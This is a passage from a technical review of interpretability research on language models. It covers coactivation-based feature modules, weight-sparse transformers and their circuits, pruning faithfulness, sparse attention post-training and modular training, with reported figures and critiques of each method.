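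Another approach is to connect features that tend to be active together. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B. For each prompt, they took the five most active latents at every token and layer, and connected two latents in neighboring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then removed latents active on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text, and treated each connected piece of the remaining graph as a component.

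The evidence for this method comes from ablation and steering. The method has no modularity score, and the main experiments include no random graphs for comparison. On prompts about the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97 per cent. With the China component set to zero, the top answers became other capitals, led by Madrid at 39 per cent. Removing the component for capital cities instead made the model more likely to continue with words such as "the" and "China".

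They could also replace one component with another. Removing the China component and amplifying the one for Nigeria made the model answer questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. The table gives the average success rates for changing the subject (such as the country or word), the relation (such as the capital or language), or both:

| Task | Subject | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
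| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On the country task, using only the single most influential latent for each subject and relation gave 83, 83 and 75 per cent. Most components also had fairly specific effects. With the components for country facts removed, the model still answered all the questions about other countries and relations correctly, and its translation accuracy fell only to 93 per cent. The verb components were much less specific, and removing them reduced accuracy to 73 per cent on country facts and 64 per cent on translation.

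These groups clearly affect the model's answers, which has not been shown for the LIB modules or the clusters of neurons. But the experiments don't establish that the groups are modules in the sense of $Q$, because correlated latents need not affect each other. If two latents are active only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, even if neither influences the other. A component could therefore be just a list of latents that respond to the same word. The researchers also removed the most widely active latents before looking for components, and some of these might have connected the components to each other. Ablating such latents in preliminary tests made the model's output incoherent, so they do matter to the computation.

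Deng and colleagues also chose the groups partly by hand. They selected components by their effects on the output, and for translation and verbs they often combined several into one. The comparison with a single latent shows that a group works better than one of its members. Showing that the grouping itself matters would also require steering with equally large sets of other latents that are active on the same words.

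A different check appears in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which studies two models trained on gene activity in single cells. It connects latents in the same layer if they are active together more often than their separate frequencies predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

If two latents are each active 1 per cent of the time and both are active 0.1 per cent of the time, their pointwise mutual information is about 3.3 bits. The study keeps only edges that would arise less than one time in a thousand in randomly permuted data, then runs the Leiden algorithm with a resolution of 1. The comparison with permuted data makes each edge more trustworthy, but testing whether the graph as a whole divides better than chance would require running the Leiden algorithm on randomized graphs too.

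### Grouping an attribution graph

Deng and colleagues developed their method partly to avoid grouping the nodes of attribution graphs by hand. But the supernodes that Ameisen and colleagues made by hand combine latents with similar meanings and effects, rather than latents with strong connections to one another, so they aren't modules.

In the six-feature graph, an analyst might combine $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$, and $a_3$ with $b_3$ to form three supernodes, if the features in each pair play similar roles. No connections lie inside these supernodes, so $Q$ is −0.38 for this grouping, compared with 0.3 for the two chains. The Leiden algorithm would therefore not automate this kind of grouping. It might help later, by dividing a graph of supernodes into separate lines of computation.

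Edge ablation could test such a division. Researchers would delete all the connections between the proposed modules and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. They would then repeat the test with random groups of the same sizes, deleting connections with the same total strength. If the proposed modules work separately, deleting the connections between them should do much less damage than deleting those between the random groups.

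## Networks trained to have few connections

All the methods so far try to describe an already trained network using few connections. Some researchers instead limit the connections during training. The resulting network certainly computes through few connections, because it has no others. It remains uncertain whether this makes the network easier to understand, how much ability it loses, and whether ordinary networks work in a similar way.

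### Holding most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers in which as few as one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, called channels, and were trained on Python code written by other language models.

After every training step, the method keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps starts at 100 per cent and usually falls to the target over the first half of training. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a weight can return if an update makes it larger than the smallest weight kept. The limit also applies to the embeddings and biases. The method exempts one table, which records how often one token follows another, so that the network doesn't use its few weights to store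 these frequencies.

Like the fixed masks on transcoders described earlier, this removes a connection on all text, but here the network itself has to change.

But sparse weights between neurons are not the same as sparse interactions between features. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao notes that the first implies the second if one takes the neurons and residual channels as the features. The two matrices from the first worked example show why this condition matters. $V$ has only two nonzero weights, but if the features lie along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, its matrix between them is

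$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has four connections. $W$ has four nonzero weights and only two connections between the same features. Training with few weights gives a network a reason to line its variables up with its neurons, since a variable spread over many neurons takes many weights to read. Whether it does so is a matter for experiment.

### Smaller circuits for simple tasks

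Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the model, that could do it. A circuit's nodes are neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

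Each node gets a trainable number that determines whether it stays, and training minimizes the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes kept. A removed node is fixed at its average value over the training data. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token.

Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

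The 16-fold difference in circuit size arises partly because size is measured by counting edges. If 20 nodes feed 20 others, a dense model has 400 edges between them, because none of its weights is zero. If only one in 16 of those weights is nonzero in a sparse model, it has 25 edges, so its circuit is 16 times smaller with the same number of nodes. The pruning also removes only whole nodes, so it can't discard individual weights in the dense model that the task doesn't need.

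Jacob Drori's replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), avoids this problem by counting nodes. Drori trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories, with between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights each. On two tasks about pronouns, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Sparse weights therefore seem to reduce the number of nodes a task needs, though not on every task.

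### A circuit that closes strings

The clearest published circuit determines which quotation mark closes a string in Python. The string opens with a bracket and either a double or a single quotation mark, and the model must close it with the same mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to both single and double opening quotation marks, so it detects that a string has begun. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output from there to the last position in the text, where a positive value makes the model more likely to predict a double mark and a negative value a single one.

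To see how this works in numbers, suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and nine other tokens get 0. The softmax gives the opening mark $e^6/(e^6+9)$, or about 98 per cent of the attention. If the second neuron's signal is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.98 or −0.98. (These values are invented, but the steps are those of the circuit.)

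The two neurons and two attention channels central to this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. A full account of these neurons and channels would also have to explain the other 32 edges. That looks feasible, whereas a single neuron in a dense model of the same width would have thousands of edges.

Other circuits are more complicated. One model closes nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, with a high average indicating nesting. The main channels in this circuit have 283 edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add 1,217. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

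The model averages over the text to tell nested lists from flat ones, and the researchers used this to predict a mistake. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The model should therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the full model did fail on such lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which hints that they also average over the text, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

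The group studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. In harder tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Circuits that pruning can invent

Drori also found that pruning can produce a small circuit the full model doesn't use. In one test, the task was to follow a sentence about a girl with "when" and one about a boy with "is", which makes no sense as English and which the model had never learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got over 95 per cent of the answers right. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes.

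Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The right pronoun matches the sex of the first name, but when the two names differ in sex, choosing the pronoun for the opposite sex to the second name gives the same answer. Drori pruned one model 100 times on such sentences, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits followed the wrong rule and failed when both names were the same sex. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent on those sentences, so it can't have relied on the wrong rule.

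Normalization explains part of this. Pruning reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, and the last normalization then scales up whatever remains, so a few nodes can have an effect that required many in the full model. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits, which generalized better in one model and worse in another.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. The criticism may therefore apply less strongly to the original circuits, which the OpenAI group also checked by hand. It concerns only the pruning, not the sparse weights. One commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to remove so as to do the most damage. A circuit that relies on discarded nodes cancelling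 each other out would fail this test.

### Interpreting weights without a task

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) uses a different test that requires neither pruning nor hand-picked tasks. It samples nonzero MLP weights, removes each one, and records where the model's predictions change. A language model then writes short programs to describe those places, such as "the token follows a quotation mark".

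They scored each program by restoring the weight only where the program applied. A good program should recover at least 75 per cent of the lost performance there, while restoring the weight everywhere else should recover at most 25 per cent. It also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens. The table gives the share of weights whose best program reliably passed on text that had played no part in writing it:

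| Model | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they were trained on the same stories, and it shows a clear benefit from sparse weights. Still, about nine in ten of the remaining weights in the sparse model have no short description of this kind. Among the weights with the largest effects in the two sparse models, about a quarter have one.

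The dense models would be expected to score low even if their features interact sparsely. If those features lie along directions that don't match the neurons, each weight contributes a little to many connections between features, so removing it has many small effects.

### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If dense networks already computed through few connections between neurons, models without the other connections should need little extra computing power to match them. The large increase is evidence that dense networks don't compute this way, but much of it has other causes.

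Sparse models need more computing power than dense ones partly because of hardware. A graphics chip normally multiplies by a stored zero as it would by any other number. If a sparse model needs as many nonzero weights as a dense one, but only one in 1,000 of its weights is nonzero, it takes about 1,000 times as many multiplications, even though each nonzero weight is just as useful. Skipping the zeros saves less time than this suggests, because the part of an Nvidia H100 chip that can do so easily has about a sixteenth of the speed of the part built for dense matrices. Comparing loss at an equal number of nonzero weights would therefore reveal more about the networks than comparing the computing power they need.

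These networks are also hard to train. The researchers needed gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, to keep training stable. Many neurons died, and the researchers don't think their method searches well for the best set of weights to keep. The rule for bringing back zeroed weights may be part of the reason, because a useful weight that needs many steps to grow is reset to zero after each one.

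The remaining cause would be a limit on what a network with few weights can represent. Nobody has separated this limit from the other causes. A first step could be to train many sparse networks of the same size from different starting points. If their losses differed widely, the networks with higher loss would have missed better solutions that few weights can represent, so poor optimization would account for part of the performance lost to sparsity.

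The results on scale fit the idea that a dense network compresses a larger sparse one. With the number of nonzero weights fixed, wider models had lower loss and smaller circuits. A wider model has more places to put the same number of weights, so its concepts need not share neurons. But the lower loss is weak evidence for compression, because a wider model can represent everything a narrower one can. With the width fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits and higher loss.

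Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a network with a fixed number of weights doesn't necessarily become simpler as it gets better at its main task.

Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. The 2026 conference abstract of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* still calls this a challenge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists unstable training and poor scalability as the method's main limitations.

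Small circuits for single prompts don't require sparse weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories with ordinary dense weights but only 8 of 8,192 neurons active in each MLP layer. In 14 of 15 examples, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's prediction, and the median was 12. A dense model matched this model's loss with an eighth as many neurons. Sparse activations can therefore make the circuit for one prompt small, even though the weights still let each neuron affect thousands of others across all text.

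### Bridges to dense models

The circuits in sparse models show that some tasks need few connections. A dense network may do the same tasks differently, since training under a different constraint can lead to a different solution.

To connect sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a "bridge" before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back, like an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels. The connections between these latents are therefore sparse by construction. The group also ran hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other, and trained them to match the dense model's predictions. Training on every mixture of layers would be ideal, but the number of mixtures doubles with each layer, so each hybrid switches models only once.

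Researchers tested a pair of four-layer models, one sparse and one dense. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark from double to single, then translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. They also changed a channel that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which doesn't. The dense model's probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

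These results show that the bridge finds directions that control the dense model's output. Many simpler methods can find such directions too, and the experiments don't test whether the dense model connects them the way the sparse model does. Training pushes the two models to agree, so some agreement is expected. Gao and colleagues describe the work as preliminary.

### Sparse attention in existing models

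It costs much less to make attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, started from trained models and trained them further with a gate on every link between two tokens. If $q_i$ is the query at token $i$, and $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value at token $j$, the output of a head at token $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)v_j, \qquad A_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^{\top}k_j)\big)$$

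where $d_k$ is the length of the keys and $\sigma$ turns the score into the probability that the gate is open. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little through. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the loss near a set limit. When the loss is below the limit, the pressure to close gates rises, and when it is above, the pressure falls.

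| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. The rises correspond to about 2 and 4 per cent less probability for the correct token. In GPT-2, a 64-token text allows 2,080 links per head, so keeping 0.22 per cent leaves about five. The true rises may be slightly larger, because further training without gates might have improved the original models. In a preliminary test on a billion-parameter model, the dense version was also trained further without gates, and the dense and sparse versions did about equally well at finding information in long texts.

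Circuits also became smaller. On a copying task, accounting for 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right answer took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across all the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

This could help with attribution graphs, which usually leave out why a model attends where it does. The group trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and looked for the attention links that carry one latent's effect on another. In the sparse version, a sixteenth as many links accounted for 90 per cent of an average edge. Calculating this for a whole graph took minutes instead of hours.

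However, the sparse model computes differently from the original. On two tasks, the two models shared only 40 to 50 per cent of their most important heads. Between matching heads, 5 to 10 per cent of the links overlapped, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for heads matched at random. Draye and colleagues conclude that the further training reorganized the computation, which they regard as the purpose of the method. The small loss in performance shows that a model can do without most of its attention links, but a sparse circuit found afterward is mainly evidence about the sparse model.

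The links also connect tokens rather than features. In GPT-2, each open link carries 64 numbers from one token to another, and these can encode many features at once. Sparse attention therefore limits how many tokens a feature can depend on, but not how many features it depends on at each token.

### Training for modules

Other researchers have trained networks to divide into separate groups of neurons. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes longer connections more. If the penalty is the size of the weight times the length of the connection, a weight of 0.5 adds a penalty of 2 across a distance of 4, but only 0.5 across a distance of 1. Gradient descent changes the weights but can't move the neurons, so the method also swaps neurons during training when this shortens their connections. Swapping two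 neurons along with their weights doesn't change the network's output.

On small tasks, the resulting networks have modules that are visible when the network is drawn. But a penalty on long connections produces clusters of nearby neurons by design, so a drawing alone can't show that each cluster has a distinct function. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards.

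One can also reward a network directly for having separate groups. Filan and colleagues did this for simple image classifiers, which became more clusterable with little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, added a "clusterability loss" that discourages connections between groups, and first reported that the trained models learned different, separate and smaller circuits. (An earlier paper on a similar loss, Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, has since been withdrawn by its first author.)

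The revised abstract, published by the research program MATS, covers image classifiers, small transformers that do modular addition, and the language models GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma. It keeps the claim about smaller circuits but reports that the clustered models were no more specialized by task than ordinary ones. Cutting the connections between groups was therefore not enough to give each group its own task.
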